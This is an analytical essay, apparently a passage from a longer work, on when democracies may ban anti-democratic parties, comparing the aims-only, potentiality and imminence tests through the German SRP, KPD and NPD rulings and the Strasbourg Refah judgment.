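# When a democracy may act against its enemies: potentiality tests, imminence tests and threats from AI capability

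## Why the timing of a party ban is difficult

In a party ban, the state dissolves a political party and forbids anyone to continue it under another name. Many European democracies allow bans on parties that would abolish democracy. The two rulings that dominate the modern discussion seem at first to conflict.

On 17 January 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), an extreme-right party, wanted to replace the country's constitutional system with an authoritarian state built on ethnic descent. The court still did not ban it. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members, according to the court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), and the judges saw no solid sign that it could succeed. In *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), by contrast, the European Court of Human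 Rights accepted Turkey's ban of an Islamist party that had won the most seats in the 1995 election and later supplied the prime minister.

Together, the rulings suggest the uncomfortable rule that a democracy must tolerate its enemies while they are weak and may act once they are close to power, when acting is hardest. Neither court put it that way, and the German judges expressly refused to wait until a hostile party's success had become probable. But timing is still a problem because of the nature of a party ban.

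### Militant democracy

A militant democracy restricts political rights in advance to stop groups that would abolish democracy. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional scholar who had emigrated to the United States, coined the term in 1937 with fascism in mind. Nitzschner points out in *Democratising militant democracy?* that Loewenstein wanted practical countermeasures and never worked out a systematic justification for them. He even used "authoritarian democracy" as a synonym for militant democracy. In *Analyzing The Risk Thresholds For Banning Political Parties After NPD II*, Hogan (2022) counts nineteen European states that have banned parties since 1945, on grounds that now include incitement to hatred and support for terrorism as well as the fear of a takeover.

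The German version grew out of the end of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that lasted from 1919 until the Nazis took power in 1933. In its NPD ruling, *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, the Federal Constitutional Court wrote that the constitution's framers included the ban clause to prevent a repetition. The framers no longer believed that a state could stay wholly neutral between parties.

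In Weimar Germany, several states banned the Nazi party in 1922, and a nationwide ban followed its failed coup in Munich in 1923. The authorities used such bans inconsistently, according to Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Self-protection mechanisms of the Basic Law*, and the party was back by 1925. It won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932. Judging by the 1928 result alone, people would have had good reason to think a ban unnecessary, so the case is an argument for acting early. It is also a reason not to expect too much of a ban, since the party had already survived one.

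### Acting on a forecast

A court that hears an application for a party ban has to judge what the party might do in the future, whereas a criminal court judges an act that has already happened. According to Hogan, such bans do not penalize forbidden conduct but dissolve the party before it can reach its goals. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court does not require a crime, and it insists that a ban does not punish ideas or beliefs. Nor does it require a concrete danger, meaning a specific threat that has already emerged, because the purpose of the ban is to keep such threats from arising.

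A party ban rests on a prediction, but its consequences are severe. In the NPD case, the applicants asked the court to dissolve the party and its youth, women's and municipal organisations, prohibit any successor and confiscate the assets. Hogan observes that where the law makes a ban depend on the degree of threat, an anti-democratic party cannot know exactly when it becomes liable to one.

The forecast must also still hold when the court rules, and a party can grow or shrink while the case is pending. When the applicants filed against the NPD in December 2013, it held seats in two state parliaments. It lost its seats in Saxony in 2014 with 4.9 per cent of the vote, just below the 5 per cent threshold, and those in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania in 2016 with 3.0 per cent. By the day of the judgment it sat in no state parliament. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018), a case note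 on the NPD ruling, recounts that the electoral strength of the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) had also collapsed by the time the court banned it in 1956, five years after the government applied for the ban.

A wrong forecast can lead a state to ban a party too early or too late. If the state bans a party that would not have succeeded, it silences the party and deprives voters of their chosen representatives without making democracy safer. If it waits too long, the ban may no longer work, or may do far more harm than it would have done earlier. A party with ministers in the cabinet may be able to block the ban, and one with millions of voters may be able to defy it.

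It is hard to reduce one of these errors without increasing the other, because both depend on the same facts. Suppose a court will ban a hostile party only once it holds a tenth of the seats in parliament. Most small extremist parties never get that far, so the court spares nearly all the harmless ones. But the few that do will have deputies, public money and a large following, and a ban that would have been easy years earlier will now cause a national crisis. If the threshold is instead one per cent of the vote, the ban is easy to enforce but falls mostly on groups that would have faded without it. Better evidence could reduce both errors if it helped the court tell which small parties were going to grow. The Nazi result of 1928 shows that a party's size is little help in predicting this. Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, observed in The Geneva Observer's *The Case for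 Banning Anti-Democratic Candidates* (2024) that a small party does not seem worth banning and a large one seems impossible to ban.

Whether a party ban is too early or too late depends on which harm the state is trying to avoid. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* distinguishes two reasons for weighing risks before a ban. The first is that a ban is unnecessary while the party can do no serious damage to democracy. The second is that the ban itself may do harm, for instance by driving supporters underground or into violence. Both reasons count against waiting until the party is in government, since by then the danger to democracy has grown and a ban may do more harm or no longer be feasible. Before that stage, the two reasons can support different timing. The case note gives the example of an anti-democratic party with 15 of 100 seats and no real prospect of joining a coalition. The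 risk to democracy is low enough for the state to wait, but it may already have waited too long to avoid the side effects of a ban, since the party has gathered a following large enough to resist.

Acting too late is also easier to detect than acting too early. The mistake usually becomes clear when the party takes office or the ban fails. A premature ban can rarely be identified, because nobody can observe what the dissolved party would have become. Müller mentions that some critics think West German democracy would probably have been fine without its bans of neo-Nazis and Communists. They may well be right, but nobody can be certain, and a government that bans a party early can always credit the ban for the calm that follows.

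In the Refah case, the European Court of Human Rights considered both the risk of banning a party too early and the risk of banning it too late. It declined to criticise the Turkish courts for not acting sooner, "at the risk of intervening prematurely", or for not waiting until the party began to put its plans into law.

### Who decides, and under what rules

The German rule is in Article 21 of the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949. Its first paragraph guarantees the freedom to found parties. Under the second, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behaviour show that they "seek" to abolish the free democratic basic order, to undermine it, or to endanger the country's existence. The Federal Constitutional Court confines the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, which is narrower than the constitution as a whole, so a party may campaign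 for a monarchy or against federalism without risking a ban. Most of the difficulty has come from the word "seek" (in German *darauf ausgehen*, roughly "to be out to"). It could mean only that the party is working towards its goal, or it could also imply that the party has some chance of reaching it.

The Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber that represents the state governments) and the federal government may each apply for a ban. A state government may also apply if the party operates only within that state. Only the Federal Constitutional Court may decide on a ban, because majority parties could otherwise use bans to get rid of competitors, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Banning political parties*. Until the court has ruled, no authority may move against the party's existence, however hostile its conduct. Lawyers call this protection the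 party privilege.

*Procedural Fairness in a Militant Democracy* explains that the court cannot open a case on its own initiative, so the timing of a German ban depends on both politicians and judges. Politicians, who compete with the party at elections, choose when to apply, and judges then decide whether the evidence is sufficient on the day of judgment. A ruling against the party also needs a two-thirds majority of the Senate, the panel of judges that hears the case. A first attempt to ban the NPD failed in 2003 for lack of that majority, after it emerged that the state had paid informants in the party's leadership. The court never reached the question of how dangerous the party was. If the conditions for a ban are met, the judges must dissolve the party and may not ask separately whether dissolution would be proportionate. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on where the threshold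 for a ban is set.

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from parties after a state has banned them. It applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds both Germany and Turkey. The Convention contains no rule on political parties, so they rely on Article 11, which protects freedom of assembly and association. A state may restrict that freedom only by a measure that is "prescribed by law", serves one of a list of aims such as public safety or the rights of others, and is "necessary in a democratic society". A party ban is necessary only if it meets a "pressing social need" and its consequences are proportionate to the threat.

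The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg leaves national authorities some room to judge what a situation requires, known as the margin of appreciation. For party bans the court keeps this margin narrow and demands "convincing and compelling reasons". Yet it gives the timing of an intervention as its example of something national authorities are better placed to judge, so timing is the point on which it is most willing to defer. This deference also means that the two rulings answer different questions. The German judges had to decide whether to ban the NPD, while the Strasbourg judges had to decide whether Turkey had overstepped its limits. A finding that a state was allowed to act when it did leaves open whether it needed to.

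### Three questions and four answers

Any test for a party ban has to address what the group wants, what it does, and how likely it is to succeed. People often use the word "dangerous" for all three, which causes much confusion.

A party's real aims may differ from its published ones, so the Federal Constitutional Court looks for them in leaders' speeches, training material and party newspapers as well as in programmes. Lawful activity counts as part of the party's conduct if it is systematic and directed at the goal. A court must also decide whose acts count. In German law the leadership's acts generally do, while those of ordinary members count only if they have a political context and the party approved or condoned them. The party's chances of success depend on its members, money, votes, seats and allies, and on whether it has some route to its goal other than elections, such as intimidation.

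A group can score high on one of these and low on another. The NPD had plainly hostile aims and worked steadily towards them, but it had no realistic chance of achieving them. Refah had an obvious chance of success, but its aims were disputed because neither its constitution nor its coalition programme proposed anything contrary to democracy. Parties may become more discreet about their aims as their chances improve. A fringe party has little to lose by being candid, whereas one that needs coalition partners and moderate voters has reasons to be discreet, and the European Court of Human Rights noted that anti-democratic parties in the past had kept their aims out of official publications until they held power. If so, waiting gives a court better evidence about a party's chances but possibly worse evidence about its intentions.

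Courts and theorists have taken four main positions on when a state may ban a party. The aims-only test, which the German court set out in its KPD ruling of 1956, allows a ban on any party that actively pursues anti-democratic aims, whatever its chances of success. The potentiality requirement, part of German law since 2017, also requires specific and weighty indications that the party could succeed. The Strasbourg court's imminence test requires plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is sufficiently imminent. On the most tolerant view, which the legal theorist Hans Kelsen held in its purest form, the state should wait for unlawful acts or never ban a party at all, even if that allows the enemies of democracy to win power by democratic means.

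## The view that hostile aims are enough: the German bans of 1952 and 1956

The best argument for the aims-only test, which leaves out a party's chances of success, is that nobody can estimate those chances while a ban would still be easy, as the Nazi result of 1928 illustrates. A court can, however, establish a party's aims from letters and speeches that already exist. The test also gives parties fair warning, because a party that wants to stay legal can change its programme but can hardly promise to stop winning votes. And the loss may seem small, since nobody has much of a claim to use democratic freedoms to take them away from everyone else.

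The Federal Constitutional Court banned two parties in the 1950s, one neo-Nazi and one Communist. This argument is much harder to defend in the Communist case.

### The Socialist Reich Party

Committed Nazis founded and led the Socialist Reich Party (SRP), which the Federal Constitutional Court banned on 23 October 1952. The court's *Press Release No. 59/1952 of 23 October 1952* (1952) describes the evidence from ten days of hearings. The party typically treated a Nazi past and continuing Nazi convictions as sufficient qualification for office. Its leader wrote in 1950 of organising it on the principles of an officer corps. The published programme was cautious and ambiguous, so the judges relied on seized letters and members' behaviour. They did so even though the party had destroyed much incriminating material before the court could order searches.

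The judges also argued that they looked so closely at conduct because modern revolutionaries rarely attack the state openly. Instead, such revolutionaries commit many small hostile acts that look legal and seem insignificant in isolation, and they may even swear loyalty to the constitution, as Hitler had. If this is right, a court that waits for a visible danger will usually act too late.

However, the case is of limited use as a precedent for banning weak parties. Hogan notes that the judges decided it mainly on the party's resemblance to the Nazis, which left the scope of the ban clause unclear. The SRP was also strong enough to have members in the Bundestag and in state parliaments, whom the court removed from their seats although no provision expressly allowed this. Even a court that required some chance of success might have banned the party.

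### The Communist Party

The KPD was already in decline when the court heard its case, so the judges had to decide whether that mattered. They first held that rejecting the highest principles of the constitution is not enough for a ban, according to the judgment's headnote, which Humanistische Union's *Parteiverbote in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* reproduces. The party must also take an "actively combative, aggressive" stance towards the existing order. In the court's terms, it must turn its ideas into a political programme that is fundamentally and permanently directed against the free democratic basic order.

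Beyond that, the court required no violence or other crime, and no concrete danger. Meier's critical 1987 study of the judgment, *Als die Demokratie streiten lernte*, quotes the central passages. The party must have a hostile intention, but it need not have attempted or prepared anything in the sense of criminal law. Programmatic speeches by its leaders can count as action. A party may be unconstitutional even if, as far as anyone can judge, it has no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future, or if it has shelved them because it sees no prospect itself.

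The point about shelved aims defeated the KPD's main defence, that it planned no revolution until Germany had reunited. The court replied that the party was already doing damage. Training its members in Marxism-Leninism might weaken public acceptance of the constitutional order, and the judges thought the order depended on that acceptance.

Meier objects that this empties the requirement of an aggressive stance. If speeches and training courses are enough, a court can judge only what the party says in them, and he calls the resulting offence "ideological high treason". He has a point, because although the requirement protects people who hold hostile ideas without organising around them, almost any functioning party trains members and campaigns for its programme. In his more recent *Wie weiter mit dem Parteiverbot*, Meier still complains that Germans expect parties to hold loyal convictions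 as well as obey the law.

### Five years from application to judgment

The government applied to ban both the KPD and the SRP in November 1951. The KPD had won 5.7 per cent of the vote at the first Bundestag election in 1949, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Communists banned!*. In 1953 it won 2.2 per cent and lost all its seats. The hearings began only in November 1954 and ended in July 1955, and another year passed before the judgment. By then the party sat in just two state parliaments, those of Bremen and Lower Saxony. *Das KPD-Verbot 1956*, a collection by Korte, Kritidis and colleagues published by a left-wing foundation, describes the party as politically almost finished.

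Hogan attributes the delay to several judges who thought the case premature, especially as the party was losing votes. In response, the government explored restructuring the court's jurisdiction to curb its power. In Hogan's account, the judges decided the case only once they were convinced the government would not give way. A law that took effect on 21 July 1956 moved party-ban cases from the court's First Senate to its Second, with a transition period until the end of August. The First Senate announced the ban on 17 August.

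The Federal Constitutional Court (1956) denied that any outside influence could sway it. The presiding judge had in mind the many letters, some of them threatening, that urged the court to stop the proceedings. That denial does not settle whether government pressure had any effect. The sequence of events makes Hogan's account plausible, but it cannot show what influenced each judge.

The judges who thought the case premature had no legal way to act on that view. The court explained in 1956 that the decision to apply for a ban lay within the government's political discretion, and that the judges could not consider political expediency. If hostile aims are enough, a court cannot reject an application because the party is in decline, and a judge with doubts can only delay. The aims-only test therefore leaves the choice of when to act almost entirely to politicians.

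### The complaint to Strasbourg

In February 1957 the KPD and two of its leaders, Max Reimann and Walter Fisch, complained to the European Commission of Human Rights. They invoked the Convention's guarantees of freedom of thought, expression and association. In an ordinary examination under Article 11, the Commission would have had to assess how much of a threat the party posed.

In its *Decision by the Commission on the Admissibility of Application No. 250/57* (1957), the European Commission of Human Rights rejected the complaint at the outset, so that examination never took place. The Commission, which at the time decided whether complaints were admissible, relied on Article 17 of the Convention, under which nobody can claim a Convention right to engage in activity aimed at destroying the rights it protects. The KPD's own statements described the dictatorship of the proletariat as a necessary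 stage on the way to communism, and the Commission held that a dictatorship would destroy many of those rights. It added that the result would be the same even if the party could prove that it now sought power solely by constitutional means, since this would not show that it had given up its goal.

Article 17, applied in this way, is an aims-only test at the European level. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* explains that applicants who fall under it lose the protection of the Convention, so nobody assesses whether the threat justified the ban. But Article 17 is a doubtful basis for banning weak parties today. The case note finds no clear rule for when it applies, although the Strasbourg institutions have used it in cases of Holocaust denial, racism and totalitarian ideologies. The German judges mentioned it only briefly in the NPD case, even though they saw the party as committed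 to National Socialism. The case note concludes that, without Article 17, the European Court of Human Rights would probably have considered a ban of the NPD premature.

### The case for acting early

Otto Kirchheimer, a German jurist whom the Nazis briefly imprisoned before he fled the country, defended both German bans. In *Otto Kirchheimer & Militant Democracy*, Schupmann finds in Kirchheimer's work an answer to the problem that a movement may be too strong to stop by the time a ban looks legitimate.

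Kirchheimer had seen the problem in the Weimar Republic. A 1922 law for the protection of the republic allowed the authorities to ban organisations, but it covered only open crimes such as political murders and attempted coups. Right-wing extremists learned to act legally, while officials increasingly used the 1922 law against the left. Kirchheimer concluded that the test should be whether an organisation's anti-democratic goals led its members to act on them, rather than whether they acted legally. In his view, neither the vagueness of the plan nor the organisation's ability to carry out an insurrection mattered.

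He also had tactical reasons for acting against parties that seemed unimportant. Even a few deputies can obstruct a parliament, enjoy immunity from prosecution and draw public money, and a small party can extract concessions from a government that needs its votes. Acting early also lets the police and the courts work at their normal pace and under their normal rules, whereas a state that waits for an emergency may have to cut short the procedures that make a ban acceptable.

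These are good reasons to worry about small parties, but most of them apply only to parties with seats. A party with no seats and no prospect of winning any cannot obstruct a parliament or bargain over a coalition.

Kirchheimer's historical example has a similar weakness. Critics of party bans point out that banning the Nazi party in 1932 would have come too late. He thought it more useful to ask what would have happened if the authorities had kept the 1923 ban in force and made Hitler serve his full sentence before deporting him to Austria. The party's later growth does make lifting the ban look like a serious mistake. But the 1923 ban followed an attempted armed coup, so even someone who wanted to wait for unlawful acts could have supported it. The example shows the danger of lifting a ban too soon, but it offers much less support for banning a party that has only pursued hostile aims by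 lawful means.

The American legal scholar Samuel Issacharoff argues more bluntly for early action. In *Types of Threats* (2015), a chapter of his book *Fragile Democracies*, he denies that a party's weakness is an objection to banning it. He argues that a surgeon would rather remove a cancerous tumour while it is small, and that whether to operate depends on the diagnosis, not on how close the patient is to death. Issacharoff separates whether a ban is justified from whether it is wise, which he leaves to pragmatic judgement.

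A doctor who calls a tumour malignant is predicting what it will do if left alone, whereas a court that finds a party's aims hostile has learned little about whether the party will grow. Some small tumours would also never have harmed the patient, and banning a party that would have stayed harmless restricts citizens' political rights unnecessarily. Issacharoff is right that weakness does not prove a party harmless, but it is still evidence, which a court applying the aims-only test must ignore.

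Kirchheimer was more cautious than his defence of the two bans suggests. He thought that taking part in politics might moderate some extremists, and he recommended deciding case by case whether to ban a party. Under the German rule of 1956, only the politicians who chose whether to apply for a ban could make that case-by-case decision.

### Hostile or merely illiberal

Hogan mainly objects that the aims-only test draws an arbitrary line. The test is easy to apply to a party that rejects democracy outright. It is harder to apply to a party that proposes election rules that make voting more difficult for certain groups, or that wants to cut funding for public protections that a persecuted minority depends on. Both policies damage democracy or human dignity without openly rejecting either. A court would have to decide whether they are anti-democratic at all, and then whether they are central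 enough to make the whole party anti-democratic.

Hogan sees two ways for a court to decide such cases. It can compare the party with movements that everyone already condemns, but then it may overlook new kinds of anti-democratic politics. Or it can ask what the party's programme would do to democracy in practice. Hogan argues that the decision then depends on a hypothetical outcome, and it is natural to ask whether that outcome would ever occur. A court that asks this is assessing risk, which the aims-only test was supposed to make unnecessary.

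The argument is weaker at this last step. A court can judge how much damage a programme would do if a party carried it out, without estimating how likely the party is to get the chance. Such an estimate would not help the court draw the line either, because a party that wants to restrict voting rights is just as hard to classify with 30 per cent of the vote as with 1 per cent. Hogan concedes that some arbitrariness remains under any test.

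The objection is still serious. If judges wrongly classify a harsh but democratic party as hostile, a risk assessment can still prevent a ban when the party has no prospect of success. The aims-only test offers no such protection. The bans of the 1950s did not expose this problem, since one party modelled itself on the Nazis and the other openly advocated a dictatorship.

### How far the youth of the republic excuses the rule

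Defenders of the two bans can reply that West Germany was young and fragile. In 1952 the court spoke of the "young German democracy". The country had no democratic tradition apart from Weimar, and Hogan accepts that such conditions made it easier to justify presuming that an anti-democratic party was dangerous.

But this reply changes the argument. If fragility justified the bans, then the danger to the state mattered, and hostile aims were a shortcut for establishing it. The shortcut was more reasonable for the SRP, whose founders came from a movement that had destroyed German democracy less than twenty years earlier, than for a Communist party that was losing votes and seats. Votes were a poor measure of the Communist threat, though, while a Communist dictatorship governed the other German state.

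West Germany's fragility also made bans riskier. Hogan points out that the court's independence was insecure in the 1950s and the constitution did not expressly protect its functions until 1968. A young democracy may have more to fear from its enemies, but it also has weaker safeguards against a government that wants to remove a rival.

The argument from fragility is weak for Germany today. In a 2014 survey, 86 per cent of Germans said they trusted the Constitutional Court, and Hogan argues that the country's institutions are no longer vulnerable to the mere existence of anti-democrats. In 2017 the court abandoned the KPD rule on prospects of success. A newly founded democracy, or an older one whose institutions had decayed, could still make the argument, but it would have to show that it was fragile. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* accepts that the memory of Weimar remains relevant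 to the timing of a ban, but considers it unlikely that it could still justify banning a party regardless of its potential.

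## The view that success must be possible: the NPD ruling of 2017

If it had applied its 1956 rule, the Federal Constitutional Court would almost certainly have banned the NPD. The seven judges found that the party met every condition for a ban except a possibility of success, and because it met the others, they refused to reimburse its legal expenses. Since the outcome depended only on the party's chances of success, the case is a good test of how much those chances should matter.

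### What it means to "seek" the end of democracy

The judges derived their whole test from the word "seek" in Article 21. They first reasoned that seeking something requires action, so a party can be banned only if it publicly fights for its hostile aims, not for merely professing them.

The action also has to be systematic. The party must work continuously towards a political order incompatible with the existing one, and the acts that count against it must reflect a basic tendency of the whole party. If a few members do something hostile while the party otherwise stays loyal, the police and the criminal courts can deal with them.

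Finally, this work must amount to "qualified preparation", meaning that the party's actions must be steps towards undermining or abolishing the free democratic basic order. *Europäisierung des Parteiverbots* (Höhner and Jürgensen, 2017) traces the phrase to German criminal law, which punishes even the preparation of certain offences against the state.

A party can nevertheless meet this condition by wholly legal and peaceful means. The full German text of the ruling, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 17. Januar 2017* (2017), explains this by citing the Nazi tactic of "legal revolution", taking power by permitted methods. Marches, speeches and election campaigns can therefore count towards a ban, although the constitution protects them.

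### Why the court does not wait for a concrete danger

The judges refused to require a concrete danger partly because of the constitution's wording. In Article 21, the verb "endanger" applies only to the existence of the Federal Republic. The constitution's drafters explicitly required an imminent danger to the democratic order for some measures, such as using the armed forces inside Germany, but not for party bans.

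The more important argument in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's German text is practical. Radical movements become harder to fight as they gain ground, and usually nobody can say exactly when their success has become likely enough to count as a concrete danger. A court that waited for that moment might find the party too strong for anyone to enforce a ban.

This is a good argument against requiring a high probability of success, but it does not justify banning a party with no prospects, since a party that cannot grow will never become too strong to ban. The judges accepted this. They called the party ban "the sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" that a democracy has against organised enemies, and they held that the state may restrict political freedom only as far as protecting the constitution requires. Protecting the constitution does not require banning a party that has no possibility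 of reaching its goal.

### What potentiality adds

The requirements of action, system and preparation differ little from those in the KPD judgment of 1956. According to the Bundestag's *Das NPD Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 17 Januar 2017*, the court took up that judgment's requirement of an "actively combative, aggressive" stance and expressly went further. It also required potentiality, meaning specific and weighty indications that success is at least possible. The party must have enough influence to give it some prospect of success, and it must actually use that influence.

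The judges require specific and weighty indications that a party's success is "at least possible". The probability of success may be low, but a court must be able to name facts about the particular party that make success possible. It is not enough to point out that small movements sometimes grow. Without this requirement, any party might meet the condition, because almost anything can happen in politics over a long enough period, as the rise of the Nazi party after 1928 illustrates.

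The Bundesrat had proposed an easier standard, under which a party meets the requirement if it designs its statements to be put into practice. The judges replied that this is true of everything a political party says. They wanted evidence that the party's calls to action might work.

The court's English translation makes the threshold look slightly higher than it is. In English, a party's success must not appear "entirely unlikely", but the German phrase, *nicht völlig aussichtslos*, is closer to "not completely hopeless". A party whose success is very unlikely but not hopeless could meet the German standard.

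In the same passage the court expressly dropped its own rule on prospects of success from the KPD ruling of 1956. The translation is misleading here too, because it attributes the old rule to a "deviating opinion". *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* points out that this suggests a dissent, although no judge dissented in 1956.

The potentiality test divides hostile parties into two groups. A party that meets every condition is unconstitutional, and the court must ban it. A party that works towards hostile aims but has no prospect of success is only anti-constitutional and remains legal. However, a constitutional amendment passed a few months after the ruling allows the court to cut off such a party's state funding.

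Höhner and Jürgensen place the new threshold between an abstract and a concrete danger. An abstract danger is one that a court presumes from the party's aims, as it did in the 1950s. A party could grow for many years between the time its success becomes possible and the time it becomes probable.

### How a party can succeed without votes

The judges weigh several factors together to decide whether success is possible. They consider the party's condition, including the size of its membership and whether that is growing or shrinking, its organisation, its finances, and its ability to mobilise supporters and run campaigns. They also look at its influence on society, as shown by its election results, publications, alliances and supporting networks. Finally, they consider the public offices and seats it holds, and its strategies and methods.

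Most of these factors measure how well a party can compete for public support, but a party might also reach its goal "by other means". The Federal Constitutional Court therefore recognised two ways of meeting the requirement that do not depend on popularity.

If a party uses violence to pursue its aims, that alone is a weighty indication that it may succeed. A second is a regional "atmosphere of fear". A party can create one without breaking the criminal law, for instance by intimidating people so much that they no longer feel able to stand for office or speak at meetings. The intimidation must be capable of doing lasting damage to free and equal participation in politics, even if only in a limited area. The judges added that the party's conduct must be objectively capable of restricting political freedom, so it is not enough that people feel threatened.

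The court counted force as evidence of possible success, even though fifty violent extremists are no closer to governing Germany than fifty peaceful ones, and violence may well cost a party support. Höhner and Jürgensen read the ruling as making a party's chances irrelevant once the court can attribute violence to it. They observe that a party relying on peaceful means has to meet a far higher standard, because it needs parliamentary majorities or coalition partners.

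The rule is easier to defend if success does not have to mean taking over the country. Article 21 also covers parties that seek to undermine the free democratic basic order, and that order includes citizens' equal right to take part in politics. If a party beats up its opponents in one town until they stop campaigning, it has already damaged that right in that town. The judges came close to this reasoning when they described violence as a serious interference with free and equal participation.

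Considering force and fear also helps to answer the objection that the court's test might have missed the Nazis in 1928. On votes alone, the Nazi party would have been a doubtful case, but its storm troopers were already fighting opponents in the streets, which would probably have been enough to meet the 2017 test. The test is more likely to miss a small party that avoids violence and grows quickly.

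### The NPD's chances at the ballot box

The NPD had once been a more serious threat. After it was founded in 1964, it entered seven state parliaments, winning between 5.8 and 9.8 per cent of the vote and 61 seats in total. In 1969 it had 28,000 members and won 4.3 per cent at the federal election, not far below the 5 per cent threshold. A ban would have been much easier to justify under the new test then than in 2017.

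By the time of the ruling, the party had fewer than 6,000 members. Its chairman told the court that membership had grown by 8 per cent in a year, but the judges gave this little weight because membership had been declining for decades. The party won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election and 1.0 per cent in the 2014 European election. The European result gave it one seat, but only because Germany no longer required a minimum share of the vote.

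The NPD no longer sat in any state parliament. In its most recent state elections it had won between 0.2 and 1.2 per cent in western Germany and between 1.9 and 4.9 per cent in the east. The judges noted that in more than fifty years it had never stayed in a state parliament permanently, and they saw no sign that this would change. No other party in the state parliaments had been willing to form a coalition with it or even to cooperate with it occasionally.

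The Bundesrat placed more weight on local politics, where the NPD held over 350 seats. But this was less than two in every thousand of Germany's more than 200,000 municipal seats. The party had won up to 27.2 per cent of the vote in some places, but most of these had only a few hundred or a few thousand inhabitants. In 2014 it won no more than 7 per cent across any of the surrounding districts.

The NPD followed a "four pillar strategy" to win over minds, the streets, the parliaments and the wider far right. In 2015 it held 192 events with a total attendance of about 23,000. Its campaign against asylum seekers seemed the most likely source of new support, since many people who would never have voted for the party shared its hostility to refugee homes.

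But the NPD often hid behind organisations that appeared neutral, and people stayed away once they noticed who was in charge. At the rallies of MVGIDA, a regional anti-Islam movement, attendance fell from around 600 to 120 after the NPD's dominance became obvious. In the Saxon town of Schneeberg, more than 1,500 people attended each of the first three marches against a home for asylum seekers. The party took a more prominent role in the fourth, and only about 250 people came, most of them from the NPD and its circle. The judges concluded that the party could sometimes draw a crowd on the issue of asylum without gaining acceptance for itself.

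The attendance figures are better evidence than the election results, which only measure how popular the party was. They also show that the party clearly had trouble turning a popular cause into support for its own programme. Other far-right groups worked with it occasionally and in particular regions, but they did not accept its leadership.

The party's former chairman, Holger Apfel, told the court that the public had always overestimated the NPD. He said its deputies had deliberately broken taboos in parliament to make the party look effective and professional. His account may be biased, since a party facing a ban has an interest in appearing weak. But two academic experts, Eckhard Jesse and Steffen Kailitz, also described the NPD as isolated or unable to reach the centre of society, and the domestic intelligence services' reports were consistent with this.

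In its press release, the Federal Constitutional Court called it "entirely impossible" that the party would achieve its aims by democratic means, inside or outside parliament. This wording was stronger than necessary, since a lack of specific and weighty evidence would have been enough to reject the application.

### Violence and intimidation

The evidence on force and fear was less one-sided. The Bundesrat pointed to 1,031 offences against homes for asylum seekers in 2015, 177 of them violent. The judges refused to hold the NPD responsible for these offences merely because its agitation had contributed to a hostile climate. Crimes by outsiders count against a party only if it gave material or organisational help, had personal links to the group responsible, or had members who took part.

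The Bundesrat also listed 57 criminal convictions of party functionaries, going back 25 years. Most were for propaganda offences and petty crime, and many had no political background. The judges could attribute about 20 violent offences over more than ten years to party members and supporters. One was an attack by functionaries of the party's youth wing on a trade union rally in Weimar in 2015. Most of the others were scuffles around political events, which the judges did not regard as a planned use of force.

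The judges concluded that they could not "(yet)" infer a basic tendency towards violence. Höhner and Jürgensen object that the word "yet" makes it look as if the NPD had only narrowly escaped a ban. That impression does seem at odds with the court's confidence that the party could not win by democratic means. But a party can turn to violence much faster than it can win a majority, so it was reasonable for the judges to be more cautious about ruling out future violence.

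The Bundesrat's best example of intimidation was Jamel, a tiny village in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania where right-wing extremists formed the majority. The judges accepted that extremist ideas permeated the village but treated it as an isolated case, involving a few people, that could not be generalised to larger places. The NPD had two of the 25 council seats in Anklam, a town the Bundesrat had also described as a stronghold, and two of 17 in Lübtheen. Both towns had active citizens' initiatives against the far right.

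Several incidents elsewhere were harder to dismiss. After a demonstration in Schneeberg, 30 to 50 people with torches gathered outside the mayor's house, but the court found no indication that the NPD had instigated or supported the gathering. The mayor of Tröglitz, a village in Saxony-Anhalt, resigned after an NPD district councillor announced a march that would pass his home. The judges doubted that the march plan had gone beyond permissible political conflict, because the authorities had approved the route and the mayor's sense of threat was subjective.

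The distinction between feelings and objective effects is sensible in general, since otherwise a party's opponents could bring a ban closer by saying they were afraid. It is less convincing in this case, because a mayor who resigns over a planned march has stopped taking part in politics, which is an observable effect. Still, a single resignation does not establish a lasting atmosphere of fear across a region. The judges acknowledged that the NPD's conduct could seriously affect people's freedom and said that the police and the criminal courts must deal with it promptly.

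### Why there is no separate proportionality test

German courts normally ask whether a serious restriction of rights is proportionate, which includes asking whether a milder measure would do. In the NPD case the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to apply this test as a separate step. It reasoned that proportionality guides a choice between options, and that Article 21 leaves the judges no choice.

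The drafters of the constitution considered giving the court discretion. In their debates of 1948 and 1949, someone pointed out that a party might be easier to control if it remained legal. They decided on a binding rule instead, so that the court would treat all parties alike.

Some scholars wanted a proportionality test that would make the state try milder measures first, such as surveillance, public information and political argument. The court replied that the availability of such measures is a reason for politicians not to apply for a ban, but is irrelevant once they have applied. Other scholars wanted to use proportionality to require that a party pose a danger before it could be banned. The court rejected this as incompatible with the preventive purpose of a ban.

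Höhner and Jürgensen think the missing test no longer makes a practical difference. In their view, the potentiality requirement already balances the freedom of parties against the protection of the constitution, because it prevents a ban where the constitution faces no threat.

That is true of bans on harmless parties. But potentiality measures only the danger from the party, not the side effects of a ban. If those might be severe, a proportionality test would at least let the judges consider them. Under the 2017 ruling, the judges would have to dissolve the party anyway, and only the politicians who decide whether to apply for a ban could consider the consequences.

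### Factors without weights

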